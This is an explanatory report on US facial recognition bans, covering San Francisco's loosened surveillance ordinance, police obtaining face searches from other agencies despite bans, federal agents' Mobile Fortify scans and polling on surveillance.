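Crime fits the timing in New Orleans much better, and supporters of repeal constantly cited the killings. But rising crime did not end bans elsewhere. Murders rose across the United States in 2020 and 2021, yet Minneapolis passed its strict ban during that rise, and the 20 other city and county bans without end dates survived it. Baltimore had more than 300 killings both in the year it passed its ban and in the year it let the ban expire, so a change in crime does not explain why the ban lapsed.

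Crime alone doesn't easily explain the 2025 proposal in New Orleans either. Murders had fallen steeply since 2022, yet the police were asking for broader powers than before. They could also cite other emergencies, since a man had driven a truck into crowds on Bourbon Street on New Year's Day and ten prisoners had escaped from the city jail in May. Kirkpatrick said that facial recognition helped identify one of the escapees on the day they broke out.

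Police demand for the technology, combined with an emergency that police can point to, therefore explains the active reversals better than the crime rate does. These two conditions were not enough in New Orleans in 2025, where the proposal failed once opponents could argue that federal immigration agents would gain access to the system. Officials may also defer to the police even when there is no emergency. In West Lafayette, Indiana, where a ban twice failed to pass, its sponsor told Dave that colleagues were worried about low police morale.

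### Are rules better than a ban?

Supporters of repeal in New Orleans argued for allowing facial recognition with safeguards. They said a face match is only a lead, so trained reviewers and a requirement for other evidence can catch mistakes before anyone is arrested. John Thomas, the city's public safety director, said police could not get a warrant based on facial recognition alone. Ferguson had argued in 2020 that members of the public also misidentify people when police publish a photograph, yet no one proposes to ban the practice. Green said the new safeguards would protect his two Black sons.

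Kirkpatrick also argued for a city-run system on the grounds of control, telling Michigan Public, "You cannot control your privacy concerns through private enterprise." Project NOLA is a private organization, and public records laws do not apply to it as they do to a police department. If the choice is between a network accountable to its founder and one accountable to the council, banning the city's own system could leave residents with less control.

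Opponents reply that better software and review procedures address only errors. Os Keyes, a researcher at the University of Washington, compared checking an algorithm for bias to making sure that a violent officer's gun isn't racist. The ACLU of Louisiana said in 2022 that the police and the repeal's sponsors had both admitted they had no evidence that facial recognition would reduce violence. In 2025, the group objected that instant alerts were incompatible with the careful manual review promised to the council in 2022.

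New Orleans's experience partly supports the opponents. The council was assured that searches would be limited, documented and reported, but officers then received live alerts outside those rules for about two years. However, the same department had earlier run searches while the city publicly promised that it did none. Neither the promise nor the rules gave anyone outside the police a reliable way to find out what officers were doing. Requiring a judge's approval would have provided an outside check before every official search, but the council removed that requirement. Because the city tested only weak rules, its experience does not show that strong ones would fail.

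A ban is easier to enforce. A council member needed to know only that police had requested a search to establish a breach of the 2020 ban. Under the 2022 rules, she also has to know which crime they were investigating and how they got the result. Rules are also easier to loosen. The 2025 proposal would have lengthened the list of crimes from 39 to 49 and moved from retrospective searches to live ones, and its supporters could present this as an update to something the city already allowed.

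### Why end dates matter

Renewing a ban that has a sunset clause takes a majority vote, just as repealing a permanent ban does. If three members of a seven-member council support a ban, three oppose it and one refuses to vote, neither side has the four votes needed to renew or repeal it. A permanent ban would therefore stay in place, while one with a sunset clause would expire.

The effect is stronger in a state legislature, where a bill usually has to pass two chambers and get past a governor. Because AB 1215 was temporary, its supporters had to get a new bill through every stage to keep it, and the failure of their 2022 bill was enough to end the ban. If it had been permanent, California's police would have had to get a repeal through the same process.

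Vermont shows that the problem with temporary bans is the expiration date. Lawmakers there also meant their prohibition to last only until they had decided what to allow, but they set no deadline, so police remain barred if lawmakers do nothing. Lawmakers could still make an exception for child exploitation cases when investigators gave them a reason to.

California's and Baltimore's bans had sunset clauses, and both lapsed at their first deadline, while only one of the 21 permanent city and county bans is known to have been repealed. The numbers are very small, and the two kinds of ban are hard to compare. Sunset clauses make lawmakers reconsider a rule when they know more about the technology, but a council unsure about a ban may also pass one only if it will expire, so bans with an end date may have had less support from the beginning. A lapse is also poor evidence that limits fail because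 the technology has become normal, since a ban can expire without any lawmaker or voter becoming more comfortable with surveillance.

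## What has happened to San Francisco's ban since 2019?

San Francisco's ban on facial recognition is still in the city's code, but voters and supervisors have loosened the rules for approving police technology and cut back the reports and audits that might reveal a breach. The city's lawyers believe the ban no longer covers police drones in car chases, and the police have admitted getting around it six times.

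### The prohibition and its first amendment

The ban, a single subsection of Chapter 19B of the San Francisco Administrative Code, makes it unlawful for any city department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition or information obtained from it. The rest of the chapter is a surveillance oversight ordinance. In its 2019 form, it let departments acquire other surveillance technology once the Board of Supervisors, the city's 11-member legislature, had approved a written policy for using it. Facial recognition was the exception, because the ban applies "notwithstanding" the rest of the chapter.

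Supervisor Aaron Peskin, who sponsored the ordinance, said on the day of the vote in May 2019 that it would be amended as policy evolved (Fortune, 2019). The first amendment came seven months later. Biometric Update's *San Francisco officials revise ban, forget government devices have in-built facial recognition* reports that officials had apparently overlooked the Apple devices the city issued to its own staff.

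The San Francisco Board of Supervisors passed the amending ordinance, *Administrative Code* (2019), by 11 votes to 0. A department may now have a device with built-in facial recognition if it needs the device for essential work, did not buy it for that feature, cannot delete the feature and does not use it. Before buying one, the department must put its reasons in writing, and each year it must certify on its website that it has followed the rules. A city employee can therefore carry an iPhone but must unlock it with a passcode, whereas Minneapolis lets its staff unlock their phones with their faces. The change does not affect the ban's grade because it permits no surveillance of the public.

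The same ordinance made the ban somewhat harder to enforce. The chapter lets people sue over violations, but no longer over those the city corrects within 30 days of receiving written notice. People can still sue over uncorrected violations, so Biometric Update overstated the change when it reported that San Francisco could no longer be sued for breaking its ban. A winning plaintiff can get a court order but no damages, and the court must make the city pay the plaintiff's legal costs.

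The ban has never fully bound the District Attorney or the Sheriff. California law prevents cities from obstructing their investigations, so each can exempt a technology from the chapter by certifying that it is necessary for investigating or prosecuting crime. The San Francisco Controller's Office audited departments' compliance with the chapter in *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025). It counted 26 exempt technologies at the District Attorney's office and 22 at the Sheriff's, and gave facial recognition software as an example for both. This exemption was in the original law, so it doesn't show that the ban has weakened since 2019.

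### Proposition E

Mayor London Breed complained for years that the chapter had "hobbled law enforcement", and in March 2024 she put the matter to voters with Proposition E. The measure attracted more than $1.4 million, according to Mission Local. One of its main funders was Chris Larsen, a technology billionaire who had already paid for a private camera network in the city. DroneDJ's *San Fransisco voters approve police drone, facial recognition use* reported that the measure passed with nearly 60 percent of the vote.

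The most general change in *Proposition E* (San Francisco Department of Elections, 2024) was to the approval rule. Under the old rule, police could not use a new surveillance technology until supervisors approved it. Now they can acquire and use it first and send supervisors a policy for it within a year. After that year, they may keep using it unless supervisors pass an ordinance disapproving the policy. The mayor can veto that ordinance, so a majority of supervisors may not be enough to stop the technology.

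A trial of GPS tags that police fire at fleeing cars shows how long board approval can take. The police ordered the trial on October 22, 2024, and the supervisors approved a policy by 9 votes to 1 on April 7, 2026 (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, *Administrative Code*, 2026). The police therefore had more than 17 months to use the tags before the elected board approved a policy. "We're figuring it out as we go," an official who led the department's drone programme told San Francisco Attorney Magazine when describing the approach.

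The one-year rule does not by itself allow a trial of facial recognition, because the ban still overrides the rest of the chapter. It is less clear whether the ban covers police drones and public safety cameras, because another clause exempts them from Chapter 19B altogether. Public safety cameras are fixed and film streets, sidewalks and the common areas of public housing. The police chief can now install one after giving notice and holding a neighbourhood meeting, without a hearing before the Police Commission, the civilian body that oversees the department. Police can fly drones during or instead of a car chase, and in active criminal investigations. They must delete footage from public places after 30 days unless an officer ranked captain or above decides it is needed for an open investigation.

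Proposition E also took away the commission's power to restrict police technology on its own. Any new restriction needs the supervisors' approval.

### Can police drones and cameras use facial recognition?

According to the city's official summary, published before the vote, a "yes" would let police use drones and cameras without approval, "including those with facial recognition technology". Matthew Guariglia of EFF disagreed, telling Mission Local that EFF's attorneys considered the ban clear and that the measure did not change it. Matthew Cagle, an attorney at the ACLU of Northern California, criticized the measure for a different reason, warning that police would test unproven surveillance systems on the city.

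After the vote, the city's lawyers confirmed part of the official reading. In *Implementation of Proposition E*, Deputy City Attorney Alicia Cabrera (2024) advised city leaders that drones used in vehicle pursuits are exempt from every requirement of the chapter, "including the prohibition on use of facial recognition technology". She wrote that public safety cameras are also exempt from the chapter, but did not mention the facial recognition ban for them. In 2025 the Controller's auditors also listed facial recognition as permitted on pursuit drones but did not list it for fixed cameras.

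Proposition E's wording supports the city more strongly on drones than on cameras. The drone provisions include a clause overriding any conflicting ordinance, whatever its date, and the ban is an ordinance. The camera provisions have no such clause, and one of them exempts only the "installation" of a camera. EFF can also point out that the ban applies notwithstanding anything else in Chapter 19B, including the exemption Proposition E added. A judge could therefore find that police may install a camera without the supervisors' approval but may not run face searches on its footage. No court is known to have ruled on either point.

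There is also no known case of San Francisco police using facial recognition on drone footage, but they have far more footage than before. *A look at SFPD's new drone program* (Melendez and Myers, 2026) found that the department was making more than 600 drone flights a month. In September 2026 the Police Commission resisted a new order on drones, according to 48 Hills' *SFPD drone spying policy faces backlash*. Critics said the order would have let officers fly drones on routine patrols and over protests. The San Francisco Public Defender's Office and other opponents argued that it unlawfully expanded drone use (*Vote No on DGO 10.12 to Instead Create a Working Group*, 2026). The commission approved new rules on October 14, but critics still found the privacy protections too weak (Kafton, 2026, *New San Francisco police drone guidelines don't protect privacy enough, some say*).

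Until January 1, 2027, supervisors need eight of their 11 votes to amend the drone and camera provisions. From that date they need only a simple majority, so six supervisors could require drones to comply with the ban.

The eight-vote rule does not cover the provision that lets police use technology for a year before approval. Cabrera advised that supervisors may not amend that provision, before or after 2027, so only voters can change it. A November 2026 ballot measure, described in the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Charter Amendment* (2026), proposed letting supervisors amend several other voter-approved ordinances, but not Proposition E. Supervisors could repeal the ban itself by majority vote, because they passed it as an ordinary ordinance, but they could not restore their own power to approve police technology in advance.

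### The lawsuit over outsourced searches

In July 2024 the nonprofit Secure Justice sued the city, alleging that police had violated the ban many times over four years, according to KALW's *A recent lawsuit claims SFPD is violating facial recognition bans* (2024). Secure Justice's director, Brian Hofer, had supported the ban in 2019, when he chaired Oakland's privacy commission, and told Fortune then that his biggest worry was that facial recognition would "get too good".

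According to 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance*, the complaint alleges that officers had police in neighbouring Daly City and a regional intelligence centre run face searches for them. Secure Justice says it received documents in 2021 that confirm this. Much of the case is about paperwork, including 42 times the police allegedly failed to give notice that the chapter requires. The Controller's audit gives this part of the complaint some support. It found that 31 technologies the city was already using in 2019 still had no approved policy, and 22 of them belonged to the police. However, the chapter allows departments to keep using such technologies while they wait for a decision, so a missing policy does not make the use itself unlawful.

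Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* reported that the police had admitted circumventing the facial recognition ban six times and blamed most of the violations on two officers. Secure Justice argues that the problem is wider.

The wording of the ban may give the city a defence. The current text refers to facial recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device", and a lawyer could argue that this does not cover a search on Daly City's computers. But the next subsection excuses a department that receives facial recognition results by accident, provided it did not ask for them and logs the event. The condition that it did not ask would have little purpose if officers could freely request results from another agency.

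The case has no known ruling, and Hofer told 48 Hills in mid-2026 that his group was still litigating (*What happened to SF's privacy culture?*). Protesters represented by EFF and the ACLU filed the earlier major suit under the chapter in October 2020, over live police monitoring of a business district's cameras during the George Floyd protests (*Williams v. San Francisco*, Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse). They lost, and lost again on appeal, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

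### The proposal to stop paying winners' legal costs

On September 30, 2025, Supervisor Matt Dorsey and two colleagues proposed to repeal the rule that makes the city pay winning plaintiffs' legal costs. Dorsey, who used to work for the police department's press office, called the chapter "absurdly detailed and onerous" and said that baseless suits had cost taxpayers hundreds of thousands of dollars. He accused the advocates who helped write the law of trying to profit from enforcing it.

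Residents and groups could still sue under the bill, although 48 Hills, a local news site that opposes it, presented it as leaving enforcement to the District Attorney and the City Attorney, who work with or represent the police. But these plaintiffs could no longer recover their legal costs, which are the only money they can recover now. A resident who spent $150,000 on lawyers and won an order stopping police from requesting face searches would get no damages and would be $150,000 poorer. Few people would bring such a case, so enforcement would fall to organisations with their own lawyers.

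Dorsey is concerned about baseless suits, but the rule he wants to repeal awards nothing to plaintiffs who lose. The city still has to pay to defend itself when it wins, as it did in the 2020 case. Ending the awards might reduce that expense, but it would deter strong cases along with weak ones. EFF argues that police will ignore a law nobody can enforce. As an example, it says San Francisco's police knowingly ignored a state law requiring them to get officials' approval before seeking military equipment, including drones.

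The San Francisco Public Press reported that the bill was still pending in July 2026, and no later vote is known. Tim Redmond, editor of 48 Hills, guessed earlier that year that seven supervisors would support it.

### Fewer reports and audits

The chapter originally required every department to report on each technology it used, and the Controller to audit compliance, every year. Supervisors have reduced both duties. In December 2024 they voted 10 to 0 for the changes in the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2024), which require departments to report only every two years. Departments no longer have to describe how often they shared data with outside bodies or what the technology cost. They must still describe complaints, including those about information from facial recognition, and list violations of their policies.

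Peskin, who had also sponsored the ban, sponsored the change, so it is poor evidence of hostility to privacy. The change also introduced a public report every six months on the technologies that still lack an approved policy. Auditors had found some of the old yearly reports nearly useless. The Fire Department, for example, reported only that it had used its drones according to policy.

In July 2026, the city changed its surveillance audit from every year to every five years as part of a 362-page revision of its codes. Staff at the City Attorney's office had worked with a Stanford laboratory that used AI to find redundant passages. The ordinance also abolished some 140 reports, about a third of those the code specifically required, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Supervisors approved it 7 to 4 on July 14 and adopted it a week later.

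Mission Local (2026) reported that Supervisor Jackie Fielder objected to the change because frequent audits protect civil liberties. Shamann Walton made a similar point. Myrna Melgar, who also voted no, agreed with the substance of the ordinance but thought it combined too many decisions in one vote. She had used an AI model, Claude, to work out what was in it. The 7–4 split therefore only partly reflects supervisors' views on surveillance, because they were also reacting to a very long bill.

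Lee Hepner, who helped write Chapter 19B as an aide to Peskin, warned that after five years the relevant data may be gone and the deadline for suing may have passed. The yearly audit had not been working as intended either. The one published in October 2025 examined departments' reports from 2022 and 2023. Still, that audit found the 22 police technologies without policies and showed that no one in the city was responsible for monitoring compliance. If audits take place only every five years, the city will usually learn of such problems later.

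### What changed, and how the ban grades now

| Part of the law | At the end of 2019 | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Departments may not use facial recognition or its results | Still in the code, but city lawyers consider pursuit drones exempt |
| Approval of other police technology | Supervisors approve a policy before use | Police may start first and continue unless supervisors object; cameras and drones need no approval from them |
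| Enforcement | People may sue after 30 days' notice, and the city pays winners' costs | Unchanged; a bill to end payment of costs was pending in July |
| Reporting | Departments report yearly, and the Controller audits yearly | Departments report every two years, and the Controller audits every five |

The approval rule has changed most. This change matters more for drones, cameras and other technology police may buy than for facial recognition, but it affects the ban indirectly. A department with many more cameras and drones has more footage on which a face search would be useful, and the cuts to reporting make an unlawful search less likely to be discovered.

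On the four-way scale, the ban is best graded as bypassed. Officers repeatedly obtained searches that the ban was meant to prevent, and none is known to have been punished. If the drone exemption is valid, a later carve-out has also narrowed the ban, but the lower of the two grades applies. The evidence is thinner than in Austin. The six admitted breaches, most of them by two officers, could instead be isolated misconduct. If so, and if EFF is right about Proposition E, the ban is close to intact for the city's police. 48 Hills argues, by contrast, that the city has weakened the ban until it has no effect. That goes too far, since the ban still gives Secure Justice a basis for suing and no one has shown that officers use facial recognition routinely.

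San Francisco fits the normalization thesis better than New Orleans does. Voters themselves loosened the rules through Proposition E nearly five years after the ban, when police already had access to thousands of public and private cameras and an official summary had mentioned facial recognition. But the campaign focused mostly on car chases and the power of the Police Commission, and voters could not accept those parts of the measure while rejecting the rest. Fear of crime was also high. Crime has since fallen and the loosening has continued, so crime alone does not explain it, although supervisors mostly presented the later changes as reducing paperwork. Supervisors have also tightened some rules. In September 2026 the city kept its license plate readers but restricted their use, according to KQED's *San Francisco Keeps Its Flock Cameras, With New Restrictions* (2026).

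## Can police under a ban still get face matches from elsewhere?

They can, and officers in several cities have done so. A detective whose city forbids facial recognition can ask a neighbouring department to run the search, accept a tip from a shop or a private camera network, or use software that tracks people by their clothes instead of their faces. A well-drafted ban can prohibit the city's own police from using most of these routes, but it cannot stop federal agents from scanning residents' faces.

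### Searches by other agencies

MacMillan's 2024 investigation is still the fullest record of officers borrowing searches despite a ban. Between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin police emailed police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away, at least six times to ask for face searches. In at least seven other cases, Leander sent results, though it wasn't clear that anyone had asked. Leander had a contract with Clearview AI, a company whose database holds billions of images copied from social media and other websites. One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and Austin detectives passed his name around. A detective who wrote to him in December 2022 said the robbery unit had recommended him.

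Some of the searches appear to have worked. An Austin officer replied "That's him! Thank you very much" to one set of photographs, and the man in them was later charged with aggravated assault. Austin's resolution lets the city manager approve exceptions for imminent danger, but the police department said neither it nor the city had authorized these searches. Clearview forbids customers to share their access, and in 2023 it began to restrict the export of results. The Leander officer seems to have avoided the export restriction by pasting images into emails.

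San Francisco officers seem to have gained less from their requests. MacMillan found that they made at least five in 2020 and 2021, in robbery, assault and stabbing cases, and none returned a match.

Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, described a method that leaves less evidence, in which police circulate a "be on the lookout" flier with a suspect's picture and another agency runs the face search without being asked. The department's spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". But the director of the regional intelligence centre told The Markup that his staff run a face search whenever they receive an identification request, so an officer can get a search by sending them a picture, without mentioning facial recognition.

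Two more cases have come out since 2024, both in cities that had no ban at the time. The Legal Aid Society (2025), which represents poor defendants in New York, alleged that the city's police had used other city agencies to do what the department's own policy forbids. In Milwaukee, police disclosed in April 2025 that they had been sending pictures to other agencies for two or three years. Morales and Gutierrez (2026) report in *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee* that the ACLU later learned of 18 investigations that used searches run by other agencies. Jannene, a reporter for Urban Milwaukee, writes that the department had no internal procedures for these searches, although its chief said they had only concerned violent crime.

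These numbers are small beside those from a city with routine access. Austin's 13 results over 21 months come to about seven a year. Police in Milwaukee, which had no ban and no software of its own, got other agencies to run searches for perhaps six to nine investigations a year. Minneapolis police, who could use their county's system before the city's ban, ran about 47 searches a year in a smaller city than either. The counts are incomplete, and Austin's includes results from only one suburb. Still, having to ask another agency seems to reduce searches a good deal, even where asking is legal.

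### Private cameras and shops

Project NOLA, the New Orleans camera network, is the largest known private source of face matches for American police. Shops are a more ordinary source. The Markup reported that Rite Aid, Home Depot and Walmart had used or tested facial recognition in their stores by 2021. A spokesman for the police in Madison, Wisconsin, told the site that officers could use facial recognition supplied by businesses despite the city's ban. Easthampton's police said that their ban's exception for outside matches did not cover businesses.

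A store's mistaken identification can lead to a wrongful arrest. A New York teenager sued Apple after its security contractor allegedly linked his name to footage of someone else stealing from its stores. According to his complaint, the officers who arrested him soon realized they had the wrong person and told him facial recognition had probably misidentified him. Apple denied using the technology in its stores. Nobody has published a count of such tips from stores, and an officer who receives a name may not know how the store got it.

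A city can stop businesses from supplying face matches to police by regulating the businesses' own use of facial recognition, as Portland, Oregon, did. While the council was considering its ban, the Oregon Bankers Association asked for an exception so that banks could give police facial recognition evidence after robberies. New York may follow Portland. Guerrero (2026), in *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition*, reports that 26 of the 51 council members had endorsed a bill to ban the technology in businesses open to the public, the most since it was first introduced in 2023. Supporters fear that shops' data will reach the police or immigration agents, though Guerrero documents no case of this happening.

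### Federal agents and Mobile Fortify

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) use a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An agent photographs a person's face or scans their fingerprints, and the app looks for a match in several databases of the agencies' parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). These include Border Patrol systems, the department's main biometric database and a service that checks the faces of international travellers, according to Biometric Update. Together, the government databases behind the app contain more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

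Illinois and Chicago sued DHS in January 2026, alleging that agents had used the app more than 100,000 times since about June 2025, an average of over 400 times a day. No newer total is public, but the department has continued to scan faces. Michigan Public's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026) reports that the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Congress in June that his department had used facial recognition on protesters and had identified people at a New Jersey protest who had also attended protests in Oregon.

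Immigration agents do not need to know whether someone is an immigrant before scanning their face. ABC7 Chicago's *Video shows immigration agents using facial recognition on minors* describes an October 2025 recording in which Border Patrol agents approach teenagers near a high school in Aurora, Illinois. One asks another, "Can you do facials?" and an agent points a phone at a boy's face. According to the Illinois complaint, DHS keeps the pictures for 15 years, including those of US citizens.

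Minneapolis has one of the strictest local bans in the country, but it did not protect residents from face scans by ICE agents. In the opinion article *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) write that agents used Mobile Fortify there throughout an enforcement campaign that, by the city's estimate, led to 4,000 arrests. The number of those arrests that involved a face scan is unknown. The ban still counts as presumed intact, because it binds only city staff and nobody has shown that they used the agents' matches. But it now does much less than it seemed to in 2021 for residents whose main worry was government tracking.

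Some local police can now also search faces through a federal app. In June 2026, *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) revealed a DHS document about a second app, for local officers whom ICE has authorized to make immigration arrests. The app compares a face with more than 250 million government records. The officer then receives either an instruction not to detain the person or a reference code for getting more information from ICE. About 1,300 police agencies belong to the programme that authorizes these arrests. The document gives a launch date of September 2025, but it is unclear how many officers use the app.

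If a city with a ban joined that programme, its officers could argue that they were scanning faces under federal authority. The stricter bans forbid city staff from using facial recognition, whoever owns it, so the rules would conflict. No court is known to have decided which would prevail. A city can avoid the question by staying out of the programme, unless its state requires it to join.

Several lawsuits challenge the federal scans:

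- Illinois and Chicago are contesting the wider enforcement campaign as well as the app. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security* lists the case as ongoing.
- In Maine, people who had watched and recorded ICE operations filed a class action in February 2026, alleging that agents used phones to identify them by their faces and license plates, Biometric Update reported. Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, found in the court records that what ICE stores about a person can reach the officials who screen travellers at the border.
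- The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, and three US citizens sued in California in July 2026. EPIC's *DHS accused of tracking immigration observers and retaliating through Global Entry* (2026) says that agents photographed, scanned or identified the three while they observed immigration operations.

DHS maintains that its methods are constitutional. Even if the plaintiffs win, they may get limits on whom agents can scan and how long DHS keeps the pictures, rather than a ban. Congress could go further. *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026) reports that five members of Congress brought back a bill on September 25 that would stop federal agencies from acquiring biometric surveillance systems and make federal grants to states depend on their passing similar bans. Earlier versions never became law.

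### Tracking people without their faces

Some video software searches for a person by clothing, hair, build or bags. Unlike a face search, it cannot identify a stranger, but it can follow him from camera to camera until he gets into a car with a readable plate or pays with a card. The video company Veritone sells one such tool, Track. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that Track had about 400 customers, including police departments and universities.

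More simply, police can ask an outside group to search its stored footage for someone they describe. According to emails that Stanley describes, a New Orleans officer asked Project NOLA for video, recorded before a robbery, of a suspect "wearing a beige cross style bag". The network's staff may have found him using facial recognition, by eye or with other software. A ban that covered only facial recognition would have forbidden only the first of these methods.

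Whether a ban covers such software depends on the ban's definitions. Gait is a measurement of the body, so a law against biometric surveillance in general, like Oakland's since 2021, can cover it. Clothing is not a biometric under any ordinary definition, but New Orleans's separate ban on tracking people by their characteristics does cover it. Few other cities seem to have passed a ban like that. Most councils wrote their bans around the technology that was in the news at the time.

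### Forbidding the tool or forbidding the results

A council can ban its police only from owning or operating facial recognition, or it can also ban them from requesting or using the results of anyone else's searches. The table compares these two kinds of ban.

| Route to a match | City may not own or operate the tool | City also may not request or use results |
|---|---|---|
| Search by a neighbouring, county or state agency | Open | Closed by law, though officers may ask anyway |
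| Match from a shop or private network | Open | Closed if police know where the match came from |
| Federal agents pass a match to city police | Open | Closed, on the same condition |
| Federal agents scan residents themselves | Open | Open |
| Tracking by clothing or build | Open | Open, unless the law names it |

Some bans fall between the two. Boston's forbids police to request a match but lets them receive one. That leaves room for the method Boudin described, because police can send out a flier without asking for a face search. Northampton's ban is ambiguous. The police chief told The Markup that her department could use matches from outside agencies and businesses. Chad Marlow of the ACLU disagreed, because the law forbids the city to spend any resources on facial recognition, including staff time. On his reading, an officer who spends ten minutes following up a match has broken the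 law. A council that wants to stop police from using outside matches would do better to say so explicitly in the law, as Minneapolis did.

Supporters of the looser wording make the serious argument that a strict ban would require detectives to disregard the name of a likely murderer whom a neighbouring agency had already identified. Mike Sena, who directs the intelligence centre used by San Francisco's officers, said he would not "just sit on" such a lead. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts, who supports bans, pointed out that police often cannot tell whether a tip began with a face search, and worried that they would ignore a rule that covered outside information.

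Austin and San Francisco both forbade the use of face-match results, and their officers obtained them anyway. This doesn't prove Crockford right, because comparing these cities with Pittsburgh is unfair to strict bans. A Pittsburgh detective who gets a match from the state breaks no rule, so there is no violation for a reporter to find. Council member Ricky Burgess said in 2020 that the city was already using facial recognition through Pennsylvania's system and called the ban "window dressing", though a police spokesperson later said the department does not use the technology. The stricter wording in Austin at least made the emails there evidence of misconduct.

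Even a strictly worded ban also needs someone to check compliance. San Francisco's requests became known through an annual report required by the city's surveillance ordinance, and Austin's through public records requests and leaked documents. A council could require officers to record the source of every identification, and ask neighbouring agencies for a yearly list of the searches they ran for its police. The yearly list would be harder to evade because the officer who wanted the search would not keep the record.

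### Does a workaround weaken support for a ban?

Workarounds support the New Orleans police chief's argument that a city would do better to run its own system. But a secret workaround cannot get the public used to facial recognition, because people do not know about it. It can affect public opinion only once someone exposes it.

Milwaukee is the clearest case of exposure strengthening a limit. At a Fire and Police Commission meeting on February 5, 2026, a commissioner asked whether the police were still borrowing face searches, and an inspector said they were. Another commissioner, Bree Spencer, said she had not known and that her "trust is diminished". The next day the department announced that its chief would ban all use of facial recognition. The county sheriff later dropped plans to work with a facial recognition supplier, although it isn't clear that the outcry was the reason.

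The admission was only one cause of the opposition. Eleven council members had written to the police chief against facial recognition in May 2025, and campaigners had been packing meetings for a year. The department was also seeking a contract with the same supplier, which gave opponents a decision to influence. The department's statement mentioned "national circumstances", and campaigners had been worried about data reaching federal agencies.

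Exposing police use of facial recognition had less effect where no decision was pending. After San Francisco's violations became public, supervisors cut back the official reporting that had revealed them. Austin is not known to have tightened its ban after exposure. New Orleans fits this pattern only in part. Exposure there led to a ban in 2020, but in 2025 it led to a failed attempt to legalize live alerts.

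Blake (2026) reports in *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers in Milwaukee’s criminal justice* that Milwaukee's ban was still in effect in September 2026, while cases involving facial recognition searches from before the ban were still in the courts. The ban is a directive from the police chief, not a city law. The department promised only to avoid facial recognition until it had a formal policy, and at a February meeting the chief suggested that it would almost inevitably end up using the technology.

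## Has public opinion become more accepting of surveillance?

Polls do not show acceptance rising steadily. In London, support for live facial recognition fell by seven points in the year to June 2026. In Scotland, where police had not adopted it, support for police face recognition in public places rose by six points between 2021 and 2025. The main American polls on police surveillance use different questions each time, so their results can't be compared over time. In both Britain and the United States, most people accept surveillance to find a missing child or a violent suspect, but far fewer accept it on an ordinary street.

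### American polls since 2019

In June 2019, a month after San Francisco voted for its ban, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, asked Americans about facial recognition. *More Than Half of U.S. Adults Trust Law Enforcement* (Smith, 2019) reported the results. Pew's 2022 report, *AI and Human Enhancement*, covered police use again with new questions.

By 2026 the argument had shifted to license plate readers, cameras that record the plates of passing vehicles and make their movements searchable. *What the Public Thinks About License Plate Readers* presents a survey by the National Policing Institute, a nonprofit that studies policing. The polling company CivicScience ran another. The camera company LiveView Technologies (LVT) hired the Harris Poll to run a third, which Boucher (2026) summarized for the company in *Survey Shows Strong Support for Security Cameras and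 ALPR in Public Spaces*. Hanwha Vision, also a camera company, had its own survey, and 98.3 FM The Word reported the results in *Public aid or public worry?*.

| Date | Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Smith, for Pew | 4,272 US adults | Do you trust police to use facial recognition responsibly? | 56% a great deal or somewhat |
| June 2019 | Same survey | Same | Is police use acceptable for assessing security threats in public spaces? | 59% acceptable, 15% not |
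| 2022 | Pew Research Center | US adults | Would widespread police use be a good or bad idea for society? | 46% good, 27% bad, 27% unsure |
| March 2026 | Boucher, for LVT | 2,089 US adults | Would you feel safer in a parking lot with plate readers than in one without? | 78% safer |
| 2026 | Hanwha Vision | 1,000 US adults | Do you support license plate readers? | 77.9% support, including 34.8% only under strict rules |
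| 2026 | CivicScience | US adults | Do you support or oppose license plate readers? | 43% support, 36% oppose |
| September 2026 | National Policing Institute | 1,435 US adults | Do you support or oppose police use in your community? | 34.6% support, 54.4% oppose |

The questions are shortened, and the September date is when the institute released its results.

Differences between the figures in this table may reflect different questions rather than a change in opinion. In 2019, 56 percent trusted the police to use facial recognition responsibly, while 46 percent later called police use a good idea. Someone can trust the police with the tool and still doubt that its widespread use would be good for society. Pew's figures on public places show a larger apparent shift, but those questions differed too. In 2019, 59 percent accepted facial recognition for assessing threats in public spaces. In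 2022, 68 percent said it was unacceptable for police to scan people walking down the street, a question that did not mention a threat.

Journalists have also seen a trend toward acceptance. Route Fifty's *Study* (2019) presented Pew's results as evidence that Americans "continue to warm" to face scans by police. According to VentureBeat's *Pew*, this was Pew's first survey of attitudes to facial recognition software, so it had no earlier results of its own for comparison.

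Two uses appeared in both Pew surveys and allow a fairer comparison, though neither involves the police. In 2019, 36 percent found it acceptable for landlords to track who enters and leaves their buildings, and in 2022, 51 percent favoured it. Over the same period, the share against employers tracking attendance rose from 41 percent to about half. People therefore seem to have become more accepting of tracking by landlords but less accepting of it by employers.

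Part of this change comes from the way Pew counted. The 2019 percentages include the 13 percent of people who had never heard of facial recognition and so gave no opinion. Leaving them out raises 2019 support for landlords' use to about 41 percent and opposition to employers' use to about 47 percent, which removes a third of the rise in support and most of the rise in opposition. Pew also replaced "acceptable" with "favor", which could account for some of the remaining change.

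### What camera companies asked

The two camera companies found that about 78 percent of people supported plate readers or felt safer with them, more than twice the support in the National Policing Institute's survey. Much of this difference comes from the questions. LVT asked people to choose between two parking lots, which probably made them think about theft. When the institute asked about police cameras in their own communities, people may have thought about who could look up their movements.

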